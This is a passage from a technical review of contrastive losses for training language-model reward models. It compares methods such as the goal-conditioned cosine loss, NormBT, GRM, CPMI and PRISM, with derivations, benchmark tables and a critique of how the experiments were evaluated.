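The two methods also treat time differently. Eysenbach and colleagues use one encoder for the present state and action and another for the goal, so their critic can represent that a puck on the table often ends up in a bin but a puck in a bin rarely ends up on the table. Nath and colleagues use one encoder and cosine similarity, which has the same value in both directions. Their rule that the goal must come later than the source therefore has no effect on the loss, and any two different tokens of the preferred response would work as well. The training is forward-looking only because the language model reads tokens in order.

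The symmetry does fix a mismatch between training and use. In training, the source token always comes from a preferred response, but in use the model also has to score tokens from bad solutions. A critic with two encoders would never have been trained on a bad token in the source position. With cosine similarity, each negative pair trains the model to make a rejected token dissimilar to a preferred one, which is close to the comparison it makes in use.

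### The limits of a cosine

The unscaled cosine that keeps the goal-conditioned loss above 0.63 also limits the ratios the critic can represent. The best critic equals a log ratio, but a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so it can represent only ratios from $e^{-1}$ to $e^{1}$, or 0.37 to 2.72.

If the model could set each similarity separately, its best choice for a ratio outside this range would be the nearest limit. A step twice as common in preferred responses would have a similarity of 0.69, while steps 3 times and 100 times as common would both have a similarity of 1. The steps would stay in order except for ties at the two limits, but the critic couldn't distinguish moderate from overwhelming evidence.

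Contrastive models of images and text avoid this limit by multiplying the similarity by a trained constant and adding a trained offset. With a multiplier of 10, the largest ratio would be about 22,000. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that adjusting these two parameters can bring the loss down to zero for a large family of arrangements. *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that, for the version of the loss it analyses, training reaches the ideal, evenly spread arrangement only if the multiplier is large enough. The required multiplier grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs and is about 4.5 for 100 pairs, whereas an unscaled cosine has a multiplier of 1. This comparison is loose, because that loss compares every item with every other, while Nath and colleagues use one negative at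 a time.

Experiments with agents give conflicting evidence about how much the limit matters. Eysenbach and colleagues found that performance fell when they scaled their vectors to a fixed length or used a learnable temperature, so they used plain dot products. But Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023) scaled their vectors to length 1 in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* and, with a version of InfoNCE, reported twice the median success rate of earlier methods.

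### What to call the similarity score

Nath and colleagues use a goal state that averages the final hidden states from thousands of problems. Scoring a solution against this average would not give the probability of a correct answer, even with a critic that met every condition of the theorem. A solution about doughnuts will never reach the final state of a solution about apples, so its true probability of reaching nearly all of the averaged states is zero. The score depends on good solutions to different problems having similar hidden states, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

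Averaging vectors can also rank partial solutions wrongly. The similarity to an average of vectors is roughly the average of the similarities to each one, and by the theorem each of these would be a log probability plus a constant. Suppose one partial solution leads to two equally common good endings with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001, and another leads to each with probability 0.1. The first is twice as likely to end well, but the second would score higher, because averaging logs amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.006 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

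The training data also came from a different model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, generated the solutions used for training, while a version of Code Llama 7B generated the ones that Nath and colleagues later scored. Two models may differ in how often they recover from a mistake, so a Q-function that is accurate for one could be wrong for the other.

The score is better described as resemblance to good responses. A score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of success or half the maximum reward. The sign is easier to interpret because 0 is the midpoint between match and mismatch.

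The similarity score can still rank responses well, because ranking needs only the right order. Nath and colleagues measured the correlation between this score and the ordinary reward on unfinished GSM8K solutions. With a linear reward head, the correlation was between 0.98 and 0.99 at all four points they tested, from 20% to 80% of the way through. With a small multi-layer network head, it was between 0.87 and 0.92. In the linear case, the similarity score is almost a rescaled version of the reward. Since the pairwise loss trains the reward to rank whole responses, much of the similarity score's ranking ability may come from that loss rather than from the theorem.

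### The pairwise loss is also contrastive

The standard pairwise loss has the form of InfoNCE with the prompt as the anchor, reward scores in place of similarities, and a single negative. Several papers derive this connection in different ways. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and arrives at the reward model's loss when there is one good and one bad sample. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) starts with an InfoNCE loss over any number of scored responses. With two responses and all the weight on the better one, this becomes the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025)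 derives DPO by using InfoNCE to estimate a ratio of probabilities, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) makes the same reduction.

The density-ratio argument also shows what the pairwise loss aims for. If preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, the best reward is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{preferred})}{p(y \mid x, \text{rejected})} + c(x)$$

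where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. The goal-conditioned loss aims for the same kind of ratio, but for hidden states inside the response. So the two terms of the combined loss mostly pull in the same direction, which helps explain why a model can train on both without trading one off heavily against the other.

The losses differ in that the goal-conditioned loss has no free term, because it compares each similarity with a fixed level of 0, whatever the prompt. If that common level carries over to the reward, scores for different problems should become more comparable, which should raise AUROC. This inference from the formulas implies that a contrastive loss should improve AUROC more than accuracy within pairs.

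Lv and colleagues give another reason to judge each pair against a fixed level. With only one negative, the gradients of an InfoNCE-style estimate vary a lot from sample to sample. In their test, gradients were much steadier for an estimate that, like the goal-conditioned loss, treats positives and negatives in separate terms. The test used a three-layer network and pairs of correlated random numbers, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a reward model.

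### Small differences produce small updates

The pairwise loss has a weakness that depends directly on how far apart the hidden states are. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, derived it from the gradient. Let $d$ be the preferred score minus the rejected score, and let the reward head be linear, with weights $w$, so that $d = w \cdot (h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ then has the length

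$$\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}\| = (1-\sigma(d)) \cdot \|h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\|$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which is near 1 when the model strongly prefers the worse response and near 0 when it strongly prefers the better one. The second factor is the distance between the two hidden states, which does not directly depend on how wrong the model is. If the hidden states are close together, the pair has little influence on training even when the model ranks it incorrectly.

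This formula is exact for the reward head. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues could prove only an upper limit proportional to the same product, assuming that the network responds smoothly to small changes, so they tested the relationship by experiment. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with distance. The correlation between distance and the full gradient factor it stands for was 0.93 in Google's Gemma 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of reward training and 0.93 after some training.

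This matters most when a tiny difference decides which response is correct. One of the paper's examples asks for a Go program that finds the largest prime factor of a number. The correct version tests whether each divisor `j` is prime. The faulty version is identical except that it tests `n`, the original number. On RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs for testing reward models, pairs in the Reasoning category had the smallest distances between responses and the weakest gradients. Safety pairs, where one response might refuse a harmful request and the other comply, were much further apart.

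The distance between a pair's hidden states affects the score gap even more strongly than it affects the gradient. A training step on one pair changes $w$ in proportion to the difference between the hidden states, and the score gap is $w$ multiplied by that same difference. If only the reward head is learning, the step therefore widens the gap in proportion to the squared distance, so a pair with a tenth of the distance improves a hundred times more slowly.

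### NormBT

Xie and colleagues correct the imbalance by giving each pair its own weight in the loss:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\mu}{\|h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\| + \epsilon}$$

Here μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the distances to shrink the weights. The method is called NormBT, after the Bradley-Terry loss it modifies. It adds negligible computation because the distances come from hidden states the model has already computed.

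An example with an average distance of 5 shows what the weights do:

| Pair | Score gap | Prediction error | Distance | Gradient at the head | NormBT weight | Gradient with NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked, nearly identical | −0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 5 | 3.1 |
| Misranked, very different | −0.5 | 0.62 | 10 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Correctly ranked, very different | 2.0 | 0.12 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

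Under the ordinary loss, the pair the model already ranks correctly has about twice the influence of the pair of nearly identical responses it ranks wrongly. NormBT reverses this, but it does not fully equalise learning. By the same head-only argument, the score gap of a pair with a tenth of the distance still grows ten times more slowly.

They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs, one sampled from the broad Unified-Feedback collection and the other the curated Skywork set. For the ordinary loss, they searched over learning rates and reported the best result. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent, with the other three categories (Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety) averaged:

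| Model and training data | Reasoning, ordinary loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Other categories, ordinary loss | Other categories, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 84.7 | 83.8 |

As the derivation predicts, Reasoning improves by an average of 5.3 points, while the other categories barely change. Xie and colleagues also found that, among the pairs on which the two Gemma models disagreed, NormBT's advantage was largest where the distances were small. In a repeat with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds per method, Reasoning rose by 5.2 points (± 2.1).

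For Gemma trained on Unified-Feedback, limiting the size of unusually large gradients raised the Reasoning score from 75.4% to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. On RM-Bench, a harder test built around subtle differences, NormBT raised overall accuracy by only 1.1 points and left accuracy on code at 50%, although subtle errors in code were the motivating example. It did better on RewardBench 2, raising the average from 30.1% to 34.2%.

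Xie and colleagues also had Gemma-based reward models pick the best of up to 402 sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored the picks with a larger 7B reward model. Models trained with NormBT picked higher-scoring responses than models trained with the ordinary loss. The researchers did not use NormBT to train a policy.

Two hidden states can also be close because the responses are about equally good, as with the two questions about a running routine. The label is then close to random, so weak updates are desirable, but NormBT would amplify the noise. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and used fairly clean data, and they warn that noisier datasets may need more care.

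### What this implies for a contrastive loss

A contrastive loss changes the distances that determine the size of the pairwise updates. Xie and colleagues did not test the contrastive and pairwise losses together and list auxiliary losses as an open question, so what follows is inference from the formulas.

In the optimistic case, pushing preferred and rejected responses apart gives close pairs more influence. For two vectors of equal length $R$ with cosine similarity $s$, the distance is $R\sqrt{2-2s}$. If training lowered the similarity of a nearly identical pair from 0.999 to 0, the distance would grow about 32-fold, and so would the pairwise gradient at the reward head for the same prediction error. The contrastive loss would then indirectly help the reward model learn subtle distinctions by making the pairwise loss more effective.

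But the contrastive loss has nearly the same bias. The gradient of a cosine similarity is proportional to the sine of the angle between the vectors, which is zero when they point the same way. For the negative term of the goal-conditioned loss, the gradient for a pair with a similarity of 0.999 is about a fifteenth as large as for a perpendicular pair. The loss may therefore separate the easy pairs first and leave the Go programs about where they were, which would worsen the imbalance.

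InfoNCE with a low temperature should do better on nearly identical pairs, because dividing the similarities by τ strengthens the gradient. At a temperature of 0.05, the gradient on a close negative is up to 20 times stronger. This favours the SimCSE design of Wang and colleagues for such pairs, at least in this respect.

Spreading all pairs out equally would achieve little. It would act like raising the reward head's learning rate, and each pair would keep the same share of the update. Adam, the optimizer Nath and colleagues used, wouldn't correct the shares either, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch rather than each pair's contribution.

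Cosine-based losses also don't constrain the vectors' lengths, and the pairwise gradient depends on lengths as well as angles. Xie and colleagues found that this matters in practice. When they based NormBT's weights on cosine similarity instead of distance, accuracy on Reasoning was 75.4%, the same as with the ordinary loss. Testing whether a contrastive loss helps with subtle errors would require recording the distances during training, with and without the extra term, and comparing them separately for close and distant pairs.

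## Experiments on telling good responses from bad

The most direct way to test a contrastive loss is to train two reward models that differ only in that loss, then compare how well they separate good responses from bad ones. Nath and colleagues did this for mathematics and conversations, and the model with the contrastive loss did better in nearly every comparison. Other groups have applied related ideas to hidden states, scores and individual reasoning steps, and their results help show how much the contrast itself contributes.

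### Correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics

Both mathematics models started from a version of Code Llama 7B that could already solve problems by writing and running Python code. Both then trained for one pass over the same 257,584 solution pairs, with the same learning rate and batch size. In each pair, only the preferred solution reaches the right final answer.

The original Code Llama model generated one solution to each problem, always choosing the most likely next token. The two reward models scored these solutions, and Nath and colleagues computed the AUROC for each test set. GSM8K and MATH come from the same sources as the training problems, while the other five come from different sources.

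| Test set | Correct solutions | AUROC, ordinary loss | AUROC, with contrastive loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9% | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.047 |
| MATH | 43.6% | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.090 |
| algebra222 | 65.6% | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.029 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1% | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.013 |
| ASDiv | 77.7% | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| MAWPS | 93.5% | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.044 |
| SVAMP | 79.6% | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.080 |

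The gain is largest on MATH, where the ordinary reward model is weakest. Its AUROC there is 0.618, so it scored a correct solution above an incorrect one only 62% of the time. The average gain on the five outside sets is 0.04.

Some of these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Algebra222 has only 222 problems, and Code Llama got about 76 of them wrong. By the usual formula, the standard error of an AUROC on so few solutions is about 0.025, nearly as large as the gain. MATH has 5,000 test problems and a standard error below 0.01, so the choice of problems can't explain a gain of 0.09.

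All seven gains have the same sign, which is encouraging, but they are not seven independent tests because they come from the same two trained models. Nath and colleagues list a single random seed for this training. If that seed happened to produce a poor ordinary model, the model would do badly on every test set.

### Why AUROC and pair accuracy can disagree

Most research on reward models reports pair accuracy. Unlike the AUROC here, pair accuracy only compares responses to the same prompt. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), for example, reports pair accuracy and counts ties as half correct.

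A reward model can therefore get a high AUROC without judging solutions at all. Suppose half the problems in a test set are easy, with 90% of solutions correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. A reward model ignores the solution and gives 1 to every easy problem and 0 to every hard one. A random correct solution and a random incorrect one then have these possible scores:

- The correct solution scores higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
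- They tie with probability 0.18, which counts as 0.09.
- The incorrect solution scores higher with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The AUROC is 0.90, higher than either model achieved on any of the seven sets. But the pair accuracy is 50%, because two solutions to the same problem always tie.

The right measure depends on how a developer uses the scores. A system that shows an answer only if its score passes a fixed threshold needs a high AUROC, and recognising hard problems is useful for that. Recognising them doesn't help a system pick the best of several answers to one question, which requires accuracy within the prompt.

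The AUROC results alone therefore leave open whether the contrastive model judges solutions better or mainly recognises difficult problems.

### Picking among solutions to the same problem

A second experiment removes the effect of difficulty. Nath and colleagues took 50 sampled solutions to each problem, had each reward model rank them, and kept the top 1, 5, 10 or 25. They measured how many of the kept solutions were correct, then took a majority vote among them. The results for MATH, in percent, were:

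| Solutions kept | Share correct, ordinary loss | Share correct, contrastive loss | Vote accuracy, ordinary loss | Vote accuracy, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8 | 51.7 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 51.1 | 54.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| 25 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
| All 50 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

A randomly chosen solution is correct 40.2% of the time. The ordinary reward model's top choice is correct 3.6 points more often, and the contrastive model's is correct 11.5 points more often. So the contrastive loss makes the model better at comparing solutions to the same problem, and the rise in AUROC can't come only from recognising which problems are hard.

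The ordinary model's top choice is also correct less often than its top ten solutions are on average, whereas a good ranking should have the highest share of correct solutions at the very top. This is probably because a few wrong solutions get extremely high scores, and picking the highest-scoring solution selects them. Reward hacking is similar, except that a policy learns to produce such solutions.

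With the contrastive loss, the share of correct solutions falls steadily as the list gets longer, as it should. When the models keep 25 solutions, the shares correct are 46.1% and 47.0%. The models therefore separate the better half from the worse half about equally well, and nearly all the difference between them is in the solutions they score highest.

GSM8K shows the same pattern with smaller gaps. The top choice was correct 84.6% of the time with the contrastive loss and 80.8% without it, compared with 74.9% for a random pick. The ordinary model did better in only one voting test, the vote among 25 GSM8K solutions, with 85.8% against the contrastive model's 85.5%.

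Neither model's top choice was as accurate as a majority vote over all 50 solutions. A vote among the contrastive model's top five solutions worked best, reaching 59.7% on MATH and 86.2% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% and 84.8% for the vote over all 50.

### Unfinished solutions

The goal-conditioned loss trains hidden states in the middle of a response, so its advantage should also appear before the solution is complete. To test this, Nath and colleagues took 50 sampled solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem and cut them off at every tenth of their length. They then scored the partial solutions and averaged the AUROCs.

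Both models generally improved when given more of the solution. The contrastive model had the higher AUROC at most points and improved steadily, while the ordinary model's AUROC fluctuated. Results on the five outside sets, which had one solution per problem, followed the same general trend.

The steadier curve fits the design, because the pairwise loss alone doesn't train the scores of unfinished text. However, this experiment again pools solutions to different problems. A reward model processes the whole problem before any of the solution, so it can reach an AUROC above 0.5 at the 10% mark just by giving lower scores to solutions to hard problems. Ranking unfinished solutions to the same problem, as in the top-K test, would show how much of the early advantage comes from detecting errors.

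The error bars in this experiment are narrow, but they reflect variation among the 50 sampled solutions. They don't show how much the curves would change if Nath and colleagues retrained the two reward models.

### Helpful and harmless conversations

Outside mathematics, Nath and colleagues used Helpful-Harmless, an Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. They trained two reward models based on Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested them on about 8,550 pairs. The contrastive loss raised pair accuracy from 68.2% to 70.5%.

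A gain of 2.3 points is well above the sampling error for a test of this size, which is about half a point for each model. Accuracy is measured on pairs, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect it. The labels are noisy, as the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers suggests, so a perfect score isn't possible and the gain may be a larger share of the achievable improvement than it seems.

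The training is again the weak point. Nath and colleagues trained each model with one seed and a learning rate of 0.0001, about eleven times the rate in the mathematics experiment. They report trying three values of the contrastive weight λ but no search over learning rates. If a lower rate had suited the ordinary model better, part of the gain would come from the choice of settings. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the ordinary loss before comparing it with NormBT, their reweighted version.

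### Keeping the ability to write text

A contrastive loss changes hidden states so that they separate good responses from bad ones. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead tried to preserve what the hidden states contained before reward training. A new reward head starts with random weights, so early training with it can distort the features the language model learned from much larger datasets.

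Their method, called GRM for generalizable reward model, keeps the layer that predicts the next token and places the reward head beside it. Both use the same hidden states. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where α sets the balance. In the simplest version, the text loss falls when the model gives the preferred response a higher probability. This is close to ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, and it never uses the rejected response. Two other versions use the DPO loss, which does contrast the two responses, with or without a second copy of the original model for reference.

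Yang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They tested it on held-out pairs from that collection and on two outside sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). Pair accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training method | Unified-Feedback, 40K | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Unified-Feedback, 400K | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
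|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM with DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM with preferred responses only | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The frozen model did worst, so the original hidden states need to change to judge responses well. But limiting how much they change helped, especially on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 pairs, the simplest GRM gained 1.1 points on the held-out pairs and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment.

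The last two rows show that, with 40,000 pairs, the version without any contrast beat the DPO version on all three tests, by seven points on HHH-Alignment. An extra loss on the hidden states can therefore help a lot by keeping the model from overfitting, even if it doesn't compare good and bad responses.

The goal-conditioned loss may therefore work partly as a general restraint on training. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Nath and colleagues lost most of the gain when they drew goal states from arbitrary responses. Comparing the two losses on the same model and data would be more informative.

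### Rebuilding hidden states from typical examples

*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the hidden states. Its method, Proto-RM, stores one set of typical vectors, called prototypes, for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. These prototypes have a different role from the averaged goal states used for steering.

The reward model replaces a response's vector with a weighted average of the typical vectors in one class, giving nearby ones more weight. A linear layer then turns this average into a score. If a response is too far from all the typical vectors, the method adds a new one. Training uses the pairwise loss plus a term that keeps the average distance between typical vectors near a chosen value. The two classes give the hidden states a good-versus-bad structure similar to that from a contrastive loss, which the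 method does not use.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for human labels, so they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 5%, 10% or 20% of each of three preference datasets. Pair accuracy rose in all nine cases. On human comparisons of summaries, it rose from 65.4% to 67.7% with 5% of the data and from 67.5% to 68.7% with 20%. On WebGPT, a dataset of comparisons between answers to questions, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

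Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Proto-RM with 20% of the data matches an ordinary reward model with all of it. On summaries, Proto-RM scored 68.7% and the ordinary model 68.9%. But the ordinary model scored 67.5% with 20% of the data, so the other 80% added only 1.4 points. Proto-RM's gain is therefore smaller than the fivefold difference in data suggests. The third dataset is little help in comparing the models because the ordinary model was already at 99%.

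### Contrast between possible scores

Contrastive training can also leave the hidden states unchanged. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, froze a trained reward model and added a network about 3% of its size. This network takes a response's hidden state and a possible score and rates how well the two fit.

Training works as follows:

1. The frozen reward model scores both responses in every preference pair. Lochab and Zhang discard the pairs that it ranks wrongly, about a quarter of the data.
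2. For each remaining response, the positive example is the frozen model's score plus a little random noise.
3. The negatives are 768 other scores, drawn at random from a wide range around the original one.
4. An InfoNCE-style loss trains the small network to pick out the positive, with a correction for how likely each score was to be drawn.

To score a new response, the method usually starts from the frozen model's score and adjusts it in up to 50 small steps to find the best fit.

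The positives and negatives here are different scores for the same response, so the loss never directly compares a good response with a bad one. The method can still correct mistakes if responses with similar hidden states usually have different scores. In effect, it smooths the original scores.

In the main experiments, the frozen reward model had only 44 million parameters. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 55.1% to 56.2%. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 35.5% on Chat-Hard but fell from 81.0% to 78.2% on Chat. On the RMB benchmark, accuracy at choosing the more harmless of two responses rose from 52.1% to 58.1%.

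Random guessing gives 50% on these pairs, so the starting model was barely better than chance on harmlessness and worse than chance on Chat-Hard. For comparison, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists an average of 93.1% on RewardBench for an 8B model from Skywork. Gains on a very weak model may not carry over to one that already gets most pairs right.

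Reward models with similar average accuracy can differ widely on specific tasks. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear reward head with a contrastive loss on frozen features, and reports two heads with similar benchmark accuracy that differ by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. The sign of the weight on length also changed between the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models, even with the same sampling method.

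### Contrast between final answers

The methods so far score whole responses. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which requires a label for every step. The usual automatic method, Monte Carlo labelling, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of compute.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, get the labels from probabilities instead. Their method, CPMI, measures how much a step raises the probability of the correct final answer $A$, compared with wrong answers $\tilde{A}_1, \dots, \tilde{A}_M$:

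$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid \text{problem, step})}{p(A \mid \text{problem})} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid \text{problem, step})}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid \text{problem})}$$

In the problem about Alice's apples, the correct answer is 8 and a common wrong answer is 12. A language model might give each answer a probability of 0.2 before reading a step. If the step raises the probability of 8 to 0.6 and lowers that of 12 to 0.05, the label is log 3 − log 0.25, or 2.48. If it raises both to 0.3, perhaps by making any numerical answer more likely, the label is 0.

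Lee and colleagues labelled 80,000 solutions with Qwen3 8B and trained a 4B process reward model on them. AUROC for single steps was 0.765 with their labels and 0.759 with Monte Carlo labels from eight attempts per step. That difference is negligible, but their labels took only 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that the Monte Carlo labels required.

The gap is wider on other measures. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the average F1 score (which combines how well the model finds errors and how well it recognises error-free solutions) was 34.6 for CPMI and 27.7 for Monte Carlo labels. A Monte Carlo variant that uses more computation reached 36.6.

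The contrast with wrong answers was essential. Labels based only on the wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.725, while labels based only on the correct answer gave 0.419, which means the model tended to score incorrect steps higher than correct ones. This may be because late steps in a solution make every candidate answer more likely, whether or not the reasoning is right.

The AUROC figures should be read with some caution, because the test counts every step after the first error as incorrect. Later steps are therefore labelled incorrect more often, and a model could reach an AUROC above 0.5 just by giving them lower scores. In a control experiment with random labels for all steps after the first, the AUROC was 0.379 instead of the expected value of about 0.5, which suggests that something other than correctness, such as position, affects the measure.

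### Contrast between reasoning steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, start from the observation that process reward models often approve too many wrong steps. In PRM800K, a standard dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. A model that learns each label separately can therefore do well by approving nearly every step.

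The PRISM method (unrelated to the human feedback dataset of the same name) applies the pairwise loss to single steps. The model reads the same unfinished solution once with a correct next step and once with an incorrect one, and the loss is lower when it scores the correct step higher. About 26,000 such pairs came from human labels.

Agrawal and colleagues created more training pairs by using later steps of the same solution as incorrect next steps. For example, when solving a quadratic equation, writing the final root is an incorrect next step if the simplification hasn't been done yet. This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labels. They also began training with pairs that were easy for the model and then moved on to harder ones.

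The method was applied to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tested on PRMBench, a benchmark of how well models judge reasoning steps. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect steps that the model approves, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct steps that it rejects.

| Training | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
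| Ordinary loss with the added data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Adding data under the ordinary loss barely helped, and training with the pairwise loss on a small set helped somewhat. Most of the improvement came when Agrawal and colleagues combined the pairwise loss with the added steps and the gradual increase in difficulty. A stricter threshold would also reduce false positives but add false negatives. PRISM had the better trade-off between the two across thresholds, so it did more than make the model stricter.

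The added data may partly explain the rise in false negatives. A later step of a correct solution is usually true but appears too early, so training on such examples could teach the model to reject correct solutions that skip a step.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade, because false positives limit what selection can achieve. Suppose a share $p$ of sampled solutions is correct, and a verifier approves wrong solutions with probability α but never rejects a correct one. With many samples, the chance of picking a correct solution approaches

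$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If 40% of solutions are correct, this limit is 49% for an α of 0.69 and 59% for an α of 0.47. Without false positives, false negatives only increase the number of samples needed. When both occur, false negatives also lower the limit, because they reduce the share of approved solutions that are correct. If the verifier with an α of 0.47 also rejected 12.7% of correct solutions, its limit would be 55%.

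### Model age, training data and replication

These methods apply their losses at different points in the reward model:

| Source | Where the added loss or change applies | What it contrasts | Main test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nath and colleagues | Hidden states | Tokens of preferred and rejected responses | Code Llama 7B, Llama 3 8B |
| Yang and colleagues | Hidden states, through text probabilities | Nothing in the simplest version | Gemma 2B |
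| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden states | Nothing directly; preferred and rejected responses have separate typical vectors | GPT-J 6B |
| Lochab and Zhang | Scores only; hidden states stay frozen | Likely and unlikely scores for one response | Pythia, 44M |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer likelihoods, which become step labels | Correct and wrong final answers | Qwen3 4B |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Step scores | Correct and incorrect next steps | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B |

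A loss on scores can still change the hidden states if training updates the whole network, but it doesn't specify how they should be arranged. The 2026 results for CPMI and PRISM therefore support contrast as a general idea but do not test the claim that hidden states should form separate groups. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from Nath and colleagues.

The models in these experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and the Code Llama model solved fewer than half of the MATH problems. Its mistakes may be easier to recognise than those of a current model, which tend to be rarer and more subtle. Stronger reward models also make fewer errors, so an added loss has less to fix.

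The choice of training data may also have increased the gain from the contrastive loss. The training and test solutions came from different models, so even the GSM8K and MATH tests used responses in a style unfamiliar to the reward model. GRM helped most on unfamiliar data, and the contrastive loss may too. A reward model trained on solutions from the same model whose responses it will score could start with a higher AUROC and gain less from the contrastive loss.

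No one seems to have published an independent replication of the gain, although Scale AI released the code. Training one of the mathematics reward models took six to seven hours on eight GPUs, so training both versions with five seeds each would take less than three days on the same machine.

There also seems to be no result for the goal-conditioned loss on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a newer and harder benchmark on which Xie and colleagues have tested NormBT. Most of its cases have one good response and three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so random guessing gives 25%. The benchmark would be a useful test of choosing among responses to the same prompt, but it would not test the AUROC gains, which depend on comparing scores across prompts. A replication would therefore need to report both AUROC and accuracy on RewardBench 2.

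## Ablations: when the contrastive loss costs accuracy

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system, retrains the system and compares the result with the original. In ablations of their mathematics reward model, Nath and colleagues varied where the negatives come from, which tokens the loss compares and what kind of reward head turns the hidden state into a score. Some versions had a lower AUROC than a model trained with the ordinary pairwise loss alone, so adding a contrastive loss can make a reward model worse.

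The table shows the AUROC of each version, with the five outside sets averaged.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | Mean of the five outside sets | Sets (of seven) below the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 | – |
| Main contrastive version | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 | 0 |
| Goal states from arbitrary responses | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 | 5 |
| Goal states averaged over the batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 | 2 |
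| Goal tokens only from the last tenth | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 | 2 |
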